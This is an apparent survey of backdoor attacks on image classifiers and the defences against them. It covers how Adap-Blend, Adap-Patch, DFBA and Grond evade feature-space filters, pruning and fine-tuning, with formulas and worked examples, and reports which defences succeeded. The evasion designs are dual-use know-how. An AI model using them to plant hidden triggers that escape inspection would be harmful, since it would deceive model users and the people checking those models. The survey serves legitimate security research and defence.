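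Varying the trigger also helps break up the cluster. Adap-Blend cuts the Hello Kitty image into 16 pieces and mixes a random half of them into each poisoned training picture at 15% opacity, so two poisoned pictures share only four pieces on average. At test time, the attack uses all 16 pieces at 20% opacity. Adap-Patch adds one of four partly transparent patches to each poisoned training picture, then uses two fully opaque patches at once at test time.

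The stronger trigger makes the attack easier to see. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured an $\ell_2$ distance of 2.06 for Adap-Patch's training images and 6.77 for its triggered test images, compared with 2.84 for BadNets.

### What the filters found

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and a small network, ResNet-20. The attacker gave the target label to 150 triggered pictures, 0.3% of the training set, and kept the correct labels on another 150 triggered pictures for Adap-Blend or 300 for Adap-Patch.

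Qi and colleagues tested activation clustering, spectral signatures and two later filters, SCAn and SPECTRE. SCAn uses a few clean pictures to estimate how much members of one class normally vary, then tests whether two groups fit a suspect class better than one. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures by estimating the mean and covariance of the clean pictures with statistics that a few outliers barely affect. It then rescales the features so that clean pictures vary equally in every direction, which makes a small shift stand out if it lies in a direction where clean pictures varied little before the rescaling.

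The table shows what share of the pictures with the attacker's label each filter removed. It also shows the silhouette score, which is higher when the groups are more separate.

| | BadNets | Blend | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR without a defence | 99.9% | 89.0% | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Removed by spectral signatures | 98.0% | 53.8% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Removed by activation clustering | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
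| Removed by SCAn | 99.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Removed by SPECTRE | 100% | 96.4% | 6.9% | 0% |
| Silhouette score | 0.474 | 0.261 | 0.107 | 0.086 |

After filtering and retraining, Adap-Patch still had an attack success rate of at least 93.1%, and Adap-Blend at least 62.0%. The SPECTRE results are the best evidence that the adaptive design works. With 150 poisoned images, activation clustering and SCAn missed ordinary Blend too, so their failure on Adap-Blend is weak evidence that the adaptive changes helped. With 300, they found 85.3% and 94.7% of Blend's poisoned images, respectively.

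The changes depend on each other. Without the correctly labelled pictures, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of Adap-Blend's poison, and the ASR after retraining fell to 9.1%. Without the weaker, varied trigger, the attack had an ASR of only 52.1% before any defence. Using less poison wasn't enough to evade SPECTRE, which still removed 84% of ordinary Blend's poisoned pictures when there were only 50. Adding correctly labelled pictures hides the poison better but makes the attack less effective. With 450 of them, SPECTRE detected none of the poison, but the ASR before filtering was down to 56.5%.

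Poison also gets harder to hide as the attacker adds more of it. With 1,000 mislabelled pictures, the trigger became so common that the network learned a strong signal for it anyway, and the filters found much more poison.

The overlap also depends on the victim's network. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by some of the same researchers, tested SPECTRE on a standard ResNet18, which has about 40 times as many parameters as the ResNet-20. SPECTRE found 90.2% of Adap-Blend's poison and 77.8% of Adap-Patch's, and retraining on the filtered data brought the ASR down to 3.9% and 1.1%. Defenders choose the network they use for filtering, so they can try several. But a larger network isn't always enough, since SPECTRE with ResNet18 found none of either attack's poison on traffic signs.

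### What control of training adds

A supply-chain attacker can make overlap part of the training objective. Qi and colleagues trace this approach through several attacks, including those of Tan and Shokri (2020) and Doan, Lao and Li (2021). The general idea is to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}+\lambda\, D\big(\phi(T(x)),\,\phi(x')\big),$$

where the first two terms are the usual losses on clean and triggered pictures, $D$ is a distance between the features of a triggered picture and those of a clean one, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Whenever the two groups drift apart, the last term pushes them back together. A data-poisoning attacker can only encourage this indirectly, through conflicting labels.

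Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DEFEAT*, applied such a penalty at several layers. Their trigger is a faint noise pattern, the same for every picture, which they optimise to push pictures towards the target class. They attach a small classifier $h^{(l)}$ to each of several late layers and train it on clean pictures to predict the class from that layer's activations $z^{(l)}$. They then freeze these classifiers and add the penalty

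$$\sum_l \lambda^{(l)}\,\big|h^{(l)}(z^{(l)}_x)-h^{(l)}(z^{(l)}_{T(x)})\big|$$

to the loss on triggered pictures, with weights $\lambda^{(l)}$ that sum to 1. It is small when a layer points to the same classes with and without the trigger. Across three datasets and three architectures, ASR was between 98.8% and nearly 100%, and BA was at most 2.2 percentage points below a clean network's.

The penalty compares a triggered stop sign with the same sign without the trigger, but activation clustering would compare it with clean speed-limit signs. Matching the clean stop sign conflicts with matching speed-limit signs near the output, where the network must still classify the triggered stop sign as a speed-limit sign. A low penalty therefore doesn't guarantee overlap with the target class.

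An attacker who controls training can make triggered and clean inputs overlap more closely without lowering the ASR. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks have made the two indistinguishable, whereas their own poisoning attacks leave a difference that can be found by fitting a boundary between them when the poisoned images are known. But the victim of a supply-chain attack has no training data to filter, so the overlap matters more against methods such as FeatureRE, which searches the model itself.

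Adaptive poisoning also offers little protection against repair. Xu, Koffas and colleagues tested SSDT, an attack that works only on images from chosen classes and adds loss terms to make triggered and clean features more similar. On CIFAR-10, its attack success rate (ASR) fell from 90.3% to an average of 1.5% after pruning and 1.2% after fine-tuning. Its ASR remained higher on the 200-class ImageNet subset, averaging 64% after three repairs.

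### A quiet backdoor or a failed one

Tajalli and colleagues found that Adap-Patch had the smallest overall footprint in feature space of the ten attacks they compared. But its backdoor barely worked in most of their tests.

| Dataset | ASR at 5% poisoning | Silhouette score | ASR at 0.3% poisoning | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30.1% | 0.254 | 92.2% | 0.050 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.7% | 0.060 | 3.0% | 0.058 |
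| Tiny-ImageNet | 41.6% | 0.067 | 0.3% | 0.245 |
| Imagenette | 20.2% | 0.082 | 0.6% | −0.046 |

The backdoor with the lowest silhouette score worked on fewer than 1% of pictures. If a network ignores the trigger, a picture of a ship with the trigger added still has the features of a ship, so it can't be distinguished from clean pictures of ships by its features.

Adap-Patch still ranked first when the researchers excluded every configuration with an ASR below 80%, but only one of its eight configurations remained, CIFAR-10 at a rate of 0.3%. Its silhouette score in that configuration was 0.050, compared with 0.355 for BadNets at the same rate. So an effective backdoor can score low on this measure, although the evidence comes from a single setting.

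The study also measured how far apart triggered and clean features lie along the directions that best distinguish them. On CIFAR-10, the working Adap-Patch backdoor scored 1.91 and the weak one at 5% poisoning scored 0.77. BadNets scored 2.54 at 0.3% poisoning, so Adap-Patch's advantage is much smaller on this measure than in the silhouette scores. This is probably because the silhouette score uses training pictures, which carry the weak trigger, while this measure uses test pictures with the full trigger.

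Oddly, more poison weakened Adap-Patch on CIFAR-10. The number of correctly labelled triggered images grows with the poisoning rate. A network can memorise a few hundred conflicting labels, but with thousands it may learn that the trigger usually changes nothing. That wouldn't explain the results on the other three datasets, where the attack did worse with less poison.

ASR appears to depend heavily on the settings. On CIFAR-10, Xu, Koffas and colleagues report an ASR of 100% for Adap-Patch at every poisoning rate from 0.3% to 5%. For Adap-Blend at 5%, they report 99.7%, while Tajalli and colleagues measured 53.9%. Both studies used ResNet18, so the attacks' training settings or implementations probably differed. It isn't safe to pair an ASR from one study with a footprint from the other.

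### Defences that use other evidence

The strong trigger that the attacker needs at test time makes the attack easier to detect. In tests by Qi and colleagues, STRIP, which blends each incoming picture with clean ones, caught 99.9% of Adap-Patch's triggered inputs while rejecting 10% of clean inputs. A weaker trigger can avoid detection, but it is less effective. When the attacker used a single patch, STRIP caught only 5.3% of triggered inputs, but the attack success rate (ASR) was just 25.6%. STRIP caught only 7.4% of the inputs triggered by Adap-Blend's faint image. Neural Cleanse, followed by retraining with the patch it recovered, reduced Adap-Patch's ASR to 2.2% but left Adap-Blend's at 72.4%.

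Other repair methods gave mixed results. Xu, Koffas and colleagues found that Adap-Blend's ASR averaged 66.1% across four pruning methods and 33.3% across five fine-tuning methods. The table breaks these results down by method and includes ordinary Blend for comparison.

| Method | Blend ASR (%) | Adap-Blend ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 99.7 |
| Fine-pruning | 100 | 95.5 |
| ANP | 0.3 | 67.7 |
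| CLP | 0.5 | 99.6 |
| RNP | 58.0 | 1.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 99.6 | 98.7 |
| FT-SAM | 1.7 | 22.4 |
| I-BAU | 8.8 | 37.3 |
| FST | 100 | 1.2 |
| BTI-DBF(U) | 100 | 7.1 |

The adaptive changes made the backdoor much harder for CLP to remove, perhaps because a network that combines the trigger with the rest of the picture has fewer channels that amplify the trigger alone. But they made it easier for FST and BTI-DBF(U) to remove. RNP also removed the backdoor, though it reduced BA from 92.7% to 78.6%.

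### Confusion training

Activation clustering and its successors train a network normally and rely on the poisoned samples standing out. Qi and colleagues argue that this lets the attacker determine whether they do, even though the defender controls the training. Their alternative, confusion training (CT), produces a network that can recognise the trigger but little else.

The defender begins with a network trained on the suspect data and a small set of clean pictures, 2,000 by default. At each step, the method draws a batch $(\tilde X,\tilde Y)$ from the suspect data with its given labels, and a batch $X'$ of clean pictures to which it assigns random wrong labels $Y^*$. It then updates the network to reduce

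$$\frac{\ell(f(\tilde X),\tilde Y)+(\lambda-1)\,\ell(f(X'),Y^*)}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is greater than 2, so the wrong labels carry more weight than the suspect data.

In the wrongly labelled batch, stop signs are labelled as many other signs, so training on it destroys the network's link between the look of a stop sign and its label. No picture in the batch has the trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the link between the trigger and the target class. After training, the defender runs the network on the suspect data and flags every picture whose predicted label matches its given label, since a match is now a sign of poison.

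The method draws new wrong labels at every step, because a network could memorise fixed ones. It never assigns the true label, which pushes agreement on clean pictures below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The backdoored network already classifies the clean pictures well enough that the defender doesn't need to label them by hand. The method runs in rounds, and each round discards the pictures with the highest loss, so the poison makes up a growing share of what remains. A clustering step picks out the likely target classes, which avoids false alarms in the others.

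CT also undermines the correctly labelled triggered pictures on which the adaptive attacks depend. With Adap-Patch and ten equal classes, the attacker gives a third of the triggered pictures the target label, and the rest keep their correct labels, spread evenly over all ten classes. The target class therefore accounts for $1/3+(2/3)/10$, or 40%, of the labels on triggered pictures, and every other class for about 7%. A normal network can use the rest of the picture to determine when to ignore the trigger. CT removes that ability, so the target class becomes the best prediction for any triggered picture.

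On CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues' confusion training (CT) detected 96.0% of Adap-Patch's poisoned images and 96.2% of Adap-Blend's, while wrongly flagging 2.8% and 3.5% of the clean images. Retraining on the remaining data left attack success rates of 1.4% and 2.2%. When given only 250 clean images, CT still detected 84.3% and 92.7% of the poisoned images, but it wrongly flagged about a fifth of the clean data. CT was stable with ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, which are harder to train.

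Xu, Koffas and colleagues got weaker results against Adap-Patch. At 5% poisoning, CT found all 2,500 BadNets pictures but only 1,808 of Adap-Patch's 2,500. It found 494 of 500 at 1% and 86 of 150 at 0.3%, where it also flagged 3,825 clean pictures. Missing 692 pictures at the 5% rate is serious, because the same study planted a fully effective backdoor with 150. Both papers used ResNet18, so the gap may be due to differences in the attack or in CT's settings.

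CT assumes that the trigger is unrelated to the normal features of the target class. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, builds its trigger from those features, so wrong labels that disrupt the class can also disrupt the trigger's link to it. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data* (2025) reports that CT fails against the Narcissus trigger, and the same weakness helps Grond evade CT. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) argues that some assumption about the data is unavoidable, because without one a backdoor trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. It proposes assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, but an adaptive attacker who weakens the trigger during training may be able to violate that assumption too.

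More recent defences look for separation in other measurements. TellTale, from *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data*, uses the spectrum of each sample's trajectory during training. Across its tests, it identified at least 95.5% of poisoned samples and wrongly flagged at most 0.61% of clean ones. *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (2025) uses influence, an estimate of how much one training example affects a network's behaviour, to counter attacks that mix poisoned and clean samples in feature space. Both methods need the training data. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) designed *BARBIE* for people who have only a finished model. It still relies on latent separability but measures it without clusters or distances, which they consider too easy for an attacker to manipulate.

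## DFBA: a backdoor written straight into the weights

The attacks so far all plant the backdoor through training. DFBA (data-free backdoor attack) instead edits the weights of a trained network. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who downloads a public image classifier, changes a few of its parameters and uploads it again. The attacker needs no images, clean or poisoned, and does no training. Editing a ResNet18 takes less than a tenth of a second on a graphics card.

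### One neuron in each layer

The attacker picks one neuron in each layer except the last and turns these neurons into a path from the trigger to the target class. The first neuron acts as a switch, and the attacker sets its weights to zero outside the patch so that the rest of the image can't affect it. Inside the patch, the attacker uses the existing weights $w_n$ to compute the trigger, setting each pixel $\delta_n$ to its highest possible value where the weight is positive and its lowest where the weight is negative. No other patch activates the neuron more strongly.

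The attacker then sets the neuron's bias to $\lambda-\sum_n w_n\delta_n$, where $\lambda$ is a small number, 0.1 by default. For a picture $x$, the switch now outputs

$$s_1(x)=\max\Big(0,\;\lambda-\sum_n |w_n(x_n-\delta_n)|\Big),$$

with the sum running over the pixels of the patch. The output is $\lambda$ for the exact trigger and zero once the weighted mismatch reaches $\lambda$.

Suppose the patch has four pixels with weights 0.5, −0.3, 0.8 and −0.6, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. The trigger is then $(1,0,1,0)$, which contributes 1.3. With a bias of −1.2, a triggered picture gives 0.1. A clean picture with $(0.9,0,0.9,0)$ in the same place looks almost identical there, but it gives $1.17-1.2=-0.03$, which the activation function turns into zero.

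Each later neuron on the path takes its input only from the one before and multiplies it by $\gamma$. In the output layer, the path connects to the target class with weight $\gamma$ and to every other class with weight $-\gamma$. In a network with four layers, $\gamma = 10$ turns the switch's 0.1 into 100. The trigger then adds 100 to the target's score and subtracts 100 from every other class's score, far more than the rest of the picture can offset.

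Cao and colleagues tested ten combinations of dataset and network, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and the ASR was 100% in all of them. BA fell because the neurons on the path no longer perform their original function, but always by less than 3 percentage points. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, it fell from 92.2% to 91.3%. Only one clean image across all ten test sets activated the path.

The switch activates only when the pixels closely match the trigger, so DFBA is probably better suited to digital files than to stickers on road signs, because lighting would change the pixel values of a printed patch. A larger $\lambda$ tolerates more mismatch, but clean pictures then start to activate the path and BA drops.

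### Handcrafted and bit-flip backdoors

Other weight-edit attacks need more than DFBA does. The handcrafted backdoor of Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) also changes parameters directly, but it uses clean pictures to guide the changes. When Cao and colleagues gave it 10,000 training pictures of handwritten digits, it reached an ASR of 94.6%, compared with 100% for DFBA, with almost the same BA. Bit-flip attacks change the weights in a computer's memory. Abbasi and colleagues describe one in which the attacker distributes a model that seems harmless until a single bit flips. In another, WBP, the attacker uses Rowhammer to plant the backdoor while the victim is fine-tuning the model. Rowhammer flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. A third, ONEFLIP, needs only one flipped bit in a model that is already running.

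### What is left to examine

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and confusion training all search a training set for poisoned data, so they can't detect DFBA, which adds none. Tajalli and colleagues couldn't compute a silhouette score for DFBA because they calculate that score from poisoned training images. The defender can examine only the model and the inputs it receives once deployed.

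If the attacker has tampered with a public model, comparing the download with the original release would expose the edit, so Abbasi and colleagues recommend tracking where models come from. This comparison is impossible when the attacker is the model's only supplier. Abbasi and colleagues also recommend checking the integrity of the hardware in case of bit flips.

Screening live inputs stops DFBA in some cases. Cao and colleagues tried PatchCleanser, which covers different parts of a picture in turn and checks whether the prediction changes. On ImageNet, it reduced DFBA's ASR to the level of random guessing when the trigger was small. A trigger of 31 by 31 pixels, about 1.9% of the picture, was too large for the cover, and the ASR stayed at 100%. The ASR was also 100% with two small copies of the trigger in different corners, because the cover can hide only one at a time. STRIP would probably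 do worse than PatchCleanser, because it blends the input with other pictures, and a blended patch no longer matches the one that the switch requires.

### What Cao and colleagues proved

The proofs compare the edited network with a pruned one, which is the same network without the neurons on the path. The pruned network has no backdoor. If an input doesn't activate the switch, every neuron on the path outputs zero, so the two networks give exactly the same answer. Three results follow, all on the assumption that none of the defender's inputs activates the path:

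- A defence that looks only at the network's outputs on those inputs reaches the same verdict on both networks. This covers MNTD, which trains a second classifier to recognise backdoored networks from their outputs.
- A defence that looks only at how the outputs change with small changes to the input also reaches the same verdict. Cao and colleagues apply this to Neural Cleanse.
- Fine-tuning on those inputs leaves the path's parameters as they are, because the gradient of the loss with respect to them is zero.

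Neural Cleanse changes its inputs as it searches for a patch, so the assumption must hold for every candidate it tries, and it usually will. The switch outputs zero whether a candidate misses by a little or a lot, so it provides no gradient to guide the search. In tests on digits and CIFAR-10, neither Neural Cleanse nor MNTD flagged any of the five DFBA networks in each test. Neural Cleanse had detected every handcrafted backdoor in Hong, Carlini and Kurakin's own experiments.

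Cao and colleagues also bound the chance that an image with uniformly random pixels activates the path by accident. The chance is at most about 3 in a billion if every weight in a 4-by-4 patch has an absolute value of at least 1 and $\lambda=1$. Real images aren't random, so the number of activations on test sets is better evidence that the assumption holds.

These guarantees cover only what a defender can learn by running the network on particular inputs, not what they can learn by reading the weights. They are much narrower than cryptographic proofs of undetectability.

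### CLP: looking for channels that amplify too much

Channel Lipschitzness based pruning (CLP), which Zheng and colleagues introduced, needs nothing except the weights. A function $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if $L$ is the smallest number for which

$$\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2\le L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

holds for every pair of inputs. It measures how strongly the function can amplify a change. A channel that turns a small patch into a decisive signal must have a large one.

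The exact constant of a channel deep in a network is hard to compute, but an upper bound is easy. Each layer applies a weight matrix $W^{(i)}$ and then an activation function. The matrix can stretch a change by at most its spectral norm $\sigma(W^{(i)})$, and the usual activation function, ReLU, can't stretch it at all. Multiplying the factors gives the channel Lipschitz bound for channel $k$ of layer $l$:

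$$\mathrm{UCLC}_k^{(l)}=\|w_k^{(l)}\|_2\;\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big),$$

where $w_k^{(l)}$ are the weights leading into that channel. The product is the same for every channel in a layer, so CLP drops it and compares only the first factor. For a convolutional channel, that factor is the spectral norm $\sigma(W_k^{(l)})$ of its weights arranged as a matrix, which is an approximation. Where batch normalisation follows, a step that rescales each channel's output, CLP first folds the rescaling into the weights.

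CLP then removes channel $k$ if

$$\sigma\big(W_k^{(l)}\big)>\mu^{(l)}+u\,s^{(l)},$$

where $\mu^{(l)}$ and $s^{(l)}$ are the mean and standard deviation over the layer's channels. The threshold $u$ is the only setting. Zheng and colleagues use 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny-ImageNet.

For example, a layer might have 64 channels, of which 21 have a value of 1.8, 21 a value of 2.0 and 21 a value of 2.2. The last channel lies on a DFBA path and has a single weight of 10. The mean is 2.13 and the standard deviation 1.01, so the threshold, three standard deviations above the mean, is about 5.1. The backdoor channel is 7.8 standard deviations above the mean, so CLP removes it. No other channel comes close to the threshold. To avoid removal, the attacker would have to lower the weight to about 2.5. A weight of 3 would still be too high, because lowering the weight also reduces the standard deviation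 and therefore the threshold.

Zheng and colleagues tested CLP on seven attacks that predate DFBA. On CIFAR-10, CLP cut the average ASR from 98.7% to 2.8% and lowered BA by 0.7 percentage points, in under three seconds on an ordinary processor. The best threshold depends on the architecture, and for VGG-16 it was about 9.

CLP relies on a channel's Lipschitz bound (UCLC) to indicate how strongly the channel responds to the trigger (TAC). Zheng and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two in a BadNets model, but *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) reports no consistent relation when attackers backdoor models that users then adapt to new tasks.

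### ANP: disturbing the neurons

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) examines the same channels as CLP, but it measures how strongly the network's output responds to a change in a channel, rather than how strongly the channel can respond to a change in the input. ANP needs some clean pictures, and it adds to the neurons' weights the noise that does the most damage on those pictures. In a backdoored network, such noise can activate the backdoor without any trigger, so ANP prunes the neurons most sensitive to it.

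The four-pixel switch shows why ANP could work on DFBA even when no clean picture activates the path. The near-match $(0.9,0,0.9,0)$ gave −0.03. If noise moves the bias from −1.2 to −1.1, the same picture gives 0.07, and the path adds 70 to the target's score. The proofs assume that the weights stay as the attacker left them, but ANP changes them.

### A small trigger with a very large internal response

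DFBA's trigger is about as conspicuous in the input as a BadNets patch: Tajalli and colleagues measured an $\ell_2$ distance of 2.99 on CIFAR-10, against 2.84 for BadNets. DFBA is far more conspicuous inside the network. Its largest channel bound was 17.8, compared with 6.09 in a clean network and at most 10.7 for the other nine attacks. Its TAC was 413, compared with about 2 to 14 for the others. Both gaps are far larger than the variation between training runs.

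Triggered pictures also lie far from clean ones in feature space. DFBA scored 15.2 along the directions that best distinguish the two groups, and no other attack scored above 2.7.

The TAC gap varies with the architecture. On VGG16, DFBA's TAC was only 5.67, which was still higher than for the two other attacks measured there. The channel bound was steadier across architectures, and on VGG16 it was 20.7 for the backdoored model and 7.75 for a clean one.

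Xu, Koffas and colleagues tested whether defences could remove DFBA from a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | BA (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.0 | 100 |
| Fine-pruning | 86.9 | 0.0 |
| ANP | 89.0 | 9.6 |
| CLP | 89.0 | 9.6 |
| RNP | 89.0 | 0.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 86.7 | 10.1 |
| FT-SAM | 86.0 | 5.2 |
| I-BAU | 85.5 | 100 |
| FST | 82.8 | 57.6 |
| BTI-DBF(U) | 84.5 | 100 |

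The four pruning methods lowered ASR to an average of 5.0%. ANP, CLP and RNP did so with almost no loss of BA, presumably because the backdoor occupies so few channels that a defender can remove it without changing much else. ASR still averaged 54.6% after the five fine-tuning methods, two of which had no effect on the backdoor.

### How the proofs fit the measurements

I-BAU and BTI-DBF(U), the two methods that failed completely, both search for a change to the input that activates the backdoor, then train the network to ignore it. The search probably fails for the same reason Neural Cleanse does, so the network learns to ignore a different change. Cao and colleagues also found an ASR of 100% after I-BAU on digits. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU lowered the ASR to 10% but also reduced BA from 80.2% to 18.6%, ruining the classifier.

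The success of pruning doesn't contradict the proofs, because pruning uses information that the proofs don't cover. CLP uses the weights. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay dormant on clean pictures, and the proofs assume that the backdoor path is dormant on those same pictures, so the dormancy that hides the path from another defence exposes it to fine-pruning.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that pruning can remove the standard attack and offer adapted versions. To evade CLP, the attacker keeps the factor $\gamma$ small in the middle layers and amplifies the signal in the output layer, which CLP doesn't prune. With a factor of 1 in the four-layer example, the switch's 0.1 reaches the last layer unchanged, and an output weight of 1,000 turns it into 100. On digits, this version kept its high ASR at every threshold they tried. But a weight of 1,000 would be obvious to a defender who inspected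 the output layer.

To evade fine-pruning, the attacker lets clean pictures activate the path too and relies on the trigger activating it much more strongly. This violates the assumption behind the proofs. Cao and colleagues report that this version also survives CLP. This is surprising because they draw the switch's new weights from a distribution with a standard deviation of 4,000, which should push its bound far above those of its neighbours.

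The DFBA paper also considers a defender who counts zero weights or looks for first-layer neurons that never activate. Replacing the zeros with tiny random values defeated both checks on CIFAR-10, with an ASR of 100% and a drop in BA of less than one percentage point. This too weakens the guarantees, because the backdoor path then depends slightly on the image outside the trigger.

The results for plain fine-tuning are harder to reconcile. According to the third result, fine-tuning can't change the path, and in Cao and colleagues' tests the ASR stayed high through 50 passes over the full set of digits. Yet Xu, Koffas and colleagues saw it fall to 10.1%. Batch normalisation, which ResNet18 uses and the digit networks didn't, may be responsible. During fine-tuning, it recentres each channel on the current batch of pictures, which could push some clean pictures past the switch's threshold and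 spoil the attacker's choice of bias. Neither study tests this explanation.

### Why an average can miss the path

DFBA looks unremarkable on Tajalli and colleagues' combined measure of trigger response and influence. On CIFAR-10, it scores 10.2, below BadNets at 16.2 and BppAttack at 21.0.

This is because the study averages the measure over all channels in the last convolutional layer, whereas the UCLC and TAC figures are maximums. Suppose 511 of the 512 channels score 2 and the one on the path scores 1,000. The average is 3.9. An attack that raises every channel to 10 averages 10 and looks worse, though none of its channels is as extreme. The average also misses the path if the path's most revealing channel lies in an earlier layer. CLP avoids both problems by comparing every channel with the others in its layer, which is why later attacks such as Grond spread the backdoor over many channels.

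## Grond: a backdoor spread across the whole network

DFBA routes its backdoor through a single channel in each layer, so a defender who removes those channels removes the backdoor. Xu and Koffas found a milder form of this weakness in all 12 attacks they collected. Some have triggers that people can barely see, and others mix triggered and clean images in feature space, but on CIFAR-10 each of the 12 fell below an ASR of 60% against at least one of nine methods that prune or retrain the network. Xu and Koffas designed Grond in response.

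An attack's failure against even one of the nine methods matters because the same method, FT-SAM, worked against all 12 attacks, so defenders would not have to guess which one to use. FT-SAM left an average ASR of 5.4%, with a maximum of 24.0% for Narcissus, a clean-label attack, and never lowered BA by more than three percentage points. ANP, the next best method, left an average ASR of 15.8% and failed against Adap-Blend. Xu and Koffas also conclude that fine-tuning generally works better than pruning, but their own figures hardly support this. Averaged over the 12 attacks, the five fine-tuning methods left an ASR of 29.0% and the four pruning methods 29.4%.

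### Removing the channels that respond to the trigger

In the backdoored networks, a few channels had a much higher trigger-activated change (TAC) than any channel in a clean network. A high TAC alone doesn't show that a channel contributes to the backdoor, so Xu and Koffas set the weights of every channel above a TAC threshold to zero and measured BA and ASR again, using a range of thresholds. They tested ten of the 12 attacks, leaving out DFST and DFBA. For all ten, at least one threshold removed the backdoor while keeping accuracy on clean pictures high.

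The backdoors therefore depended on those channels, which ordinary classification mostly didn't need. Removing them is like deleting the yellow-square detector in the toy network. A triggered stop sign again scores 4 for "stop" and 1 for "speed limit", and clean signs keep their scores.

A defender can't run this experiment without the trigger, but it explains why CLP, ANP and the other practical methods work against these attacks. The methods are designed to find the same channels in other ways, and these attacks left a separate group of channels to find.

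### FT-SAM: shrinking the large weights

A trigger has to override everything else in the picture, so training tends to enlarge the weights that carry its signal. According to Xu and Koffas, FT-SAM builds on the observation that neurons involved in a backdoor tend to have larger weights, and uses fine-tuning to correct the outliers.

The method adapts sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low even after the most harmful small change to its weights. With $L$ the loss on clean pictures, $\theta$ the weights and $v$ the change, the problem is

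$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|T_\theta^{-1}v\|_2\le\rho}\; L(\theta+v),$$

where $T_\theta$ is a diagonal matrix of the absolute values $|\theta_i|$ and $\rho$ limits the size of the change. Dividing by $T_\theta$ makes the limit proportional, so a weight of 10 may move ten times as far as a weight of 1. For small changes, the worst case adds roughly

$$\rho\,\sqrt{\sum_i \theta_i^2 g_i^2}$$

to the loss, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to weight $i$. If two weights of 1 and 10 both have a gradient of 0.1, the larger one accounts for 99% of the sum under the root. Training can lower this penalty most easily by shrinking the large weight, which also weakens the backdoor that relies on it.

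### How Grond avoids conspicuous channels

Grond has two parts. The first is a faint trigger made from features of the target class. The attacker trains a separate clean network $f_s$ and searches for a single pattern $\delta$ that pushes as many pictures as possible towards the target class $t$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\ell\big(f_s(x+\delta),\,t\big).$$

In the main experiments, the pattern $\delta$ changes no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. The attacker adds $\delta$ to some training pictures of the target class and keeps their correct labels. At test time, adding $\delta$ to a picture of any class makes the model predict the target class.

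The clean network has no backdoor, so the search can only exploit features that the network already uses to recognise the target class. A network therefore learns the trigger by strengthening an existing response rather than building a new one. In the toy network, the pattern might raise the second feature, which responds to round signs with numerals, from 1 to 5. A stop sign then scores 4 for "stop" and 5 for "speed limit", and the yellow-square detector is not involved. A defender could delete the second feature, but the network would then stop recognising real speed-limit signs.

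The second part, damping, happens after each pass through the training data. The attacker applies CLP's test, with a threshold of three standard deviations, and replaces the weights of any channel that exceeds it with the layer's average weights. The next pass has to rebuild the lost part of the backdoor, and the attacker again damps any channel that grows too prominent. Over many passes, this spreads the backdoor across the network. Xu and Koffas first tried setting the weights to zero, as CLP does, but training then failed to converge.

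In the same channel-removal experiment on a Grond network, deleting the channels with the highest TAC lowered accuracy on clean pictures. FT-SAM changed a few channels a great deal in a BadNets network, but its changes to the Grond network were smaller, and no channel changed much more than the others.

### Resistance to repair

The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 after each repair. It includes Narcissus because that was the most resistant of the 12 earlier attacks. Narcissus also builds its trigger from features of the target class, but needs only poisoned data.

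| Method | Narcissus, 5% poisoned | Grond, 5% poisoned | Grond, 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.6% | 98.0% | 92.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 96.5% | 99.7% | 91.0% |
| ANP | 49.2% | 94.0% | 84.0% |
| CLP | 97.8% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| RNP | 94.6% | 85.2% | 84.6% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.9% | 94.3% | 83.0% |
| FT-SAM | 24.0% | 80.1% | 76.9% |
| I-BAU | 51.7% | 93.9% | 79.7% |
| FST | 54.2% | 99.9% | 92.7% |
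| BTI-DBF(U) | 98.1% | 99.0% | 91.8% |

At a poisoning rate of 5%, Grond's ASR averages 91.7% after pruning and 93.4% after fine-tuning, compared with 84.5% and 64.2% for Narcissus. Surviving CLP is weak evidence of robustness, because the attacker trains the network to pass CLP's test. The results for ANP, RNP and FT-SAM are more informative, since the attack doesn't use those methods during training.

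Xu and Koffas also tried two defences aimed at Grond itself. Adding random noise to the batch-normalisation parameters lowered BA from 94.2% to 84.3% at the highest setting, but ASR rose to 99.7%. Adversarial training, which is meant to harden a network against small malicious input changes such as Grond's trigger, left an ASR of 89.7% on ResNet18 and lowered BA from 93.4% to 88.6%.

### Resistance to detection

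For each poisoning rate, Xu and Koffas trained 20 Grond networks and ran five trigger-inversion methods on them. At 5%, Neural Cleanse and TABOR each flagged 5 of the 20, BTI-DBF flagged 3, and FeatureRE and UNICORN flagged none. At 0.5%, Neural Cleanse flagged only one.

Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch, so it is poorly suited to detecting Grond's pattern, which covers the whole image. Xu and Koffas suspect that FeatureRE depends too much on the trigger's features being separate from other features. FeatureRE's mask may also be too small to cover a backdoor spread over many channels. UNICORN's result is harder to interpret because of its high false-positive rate.

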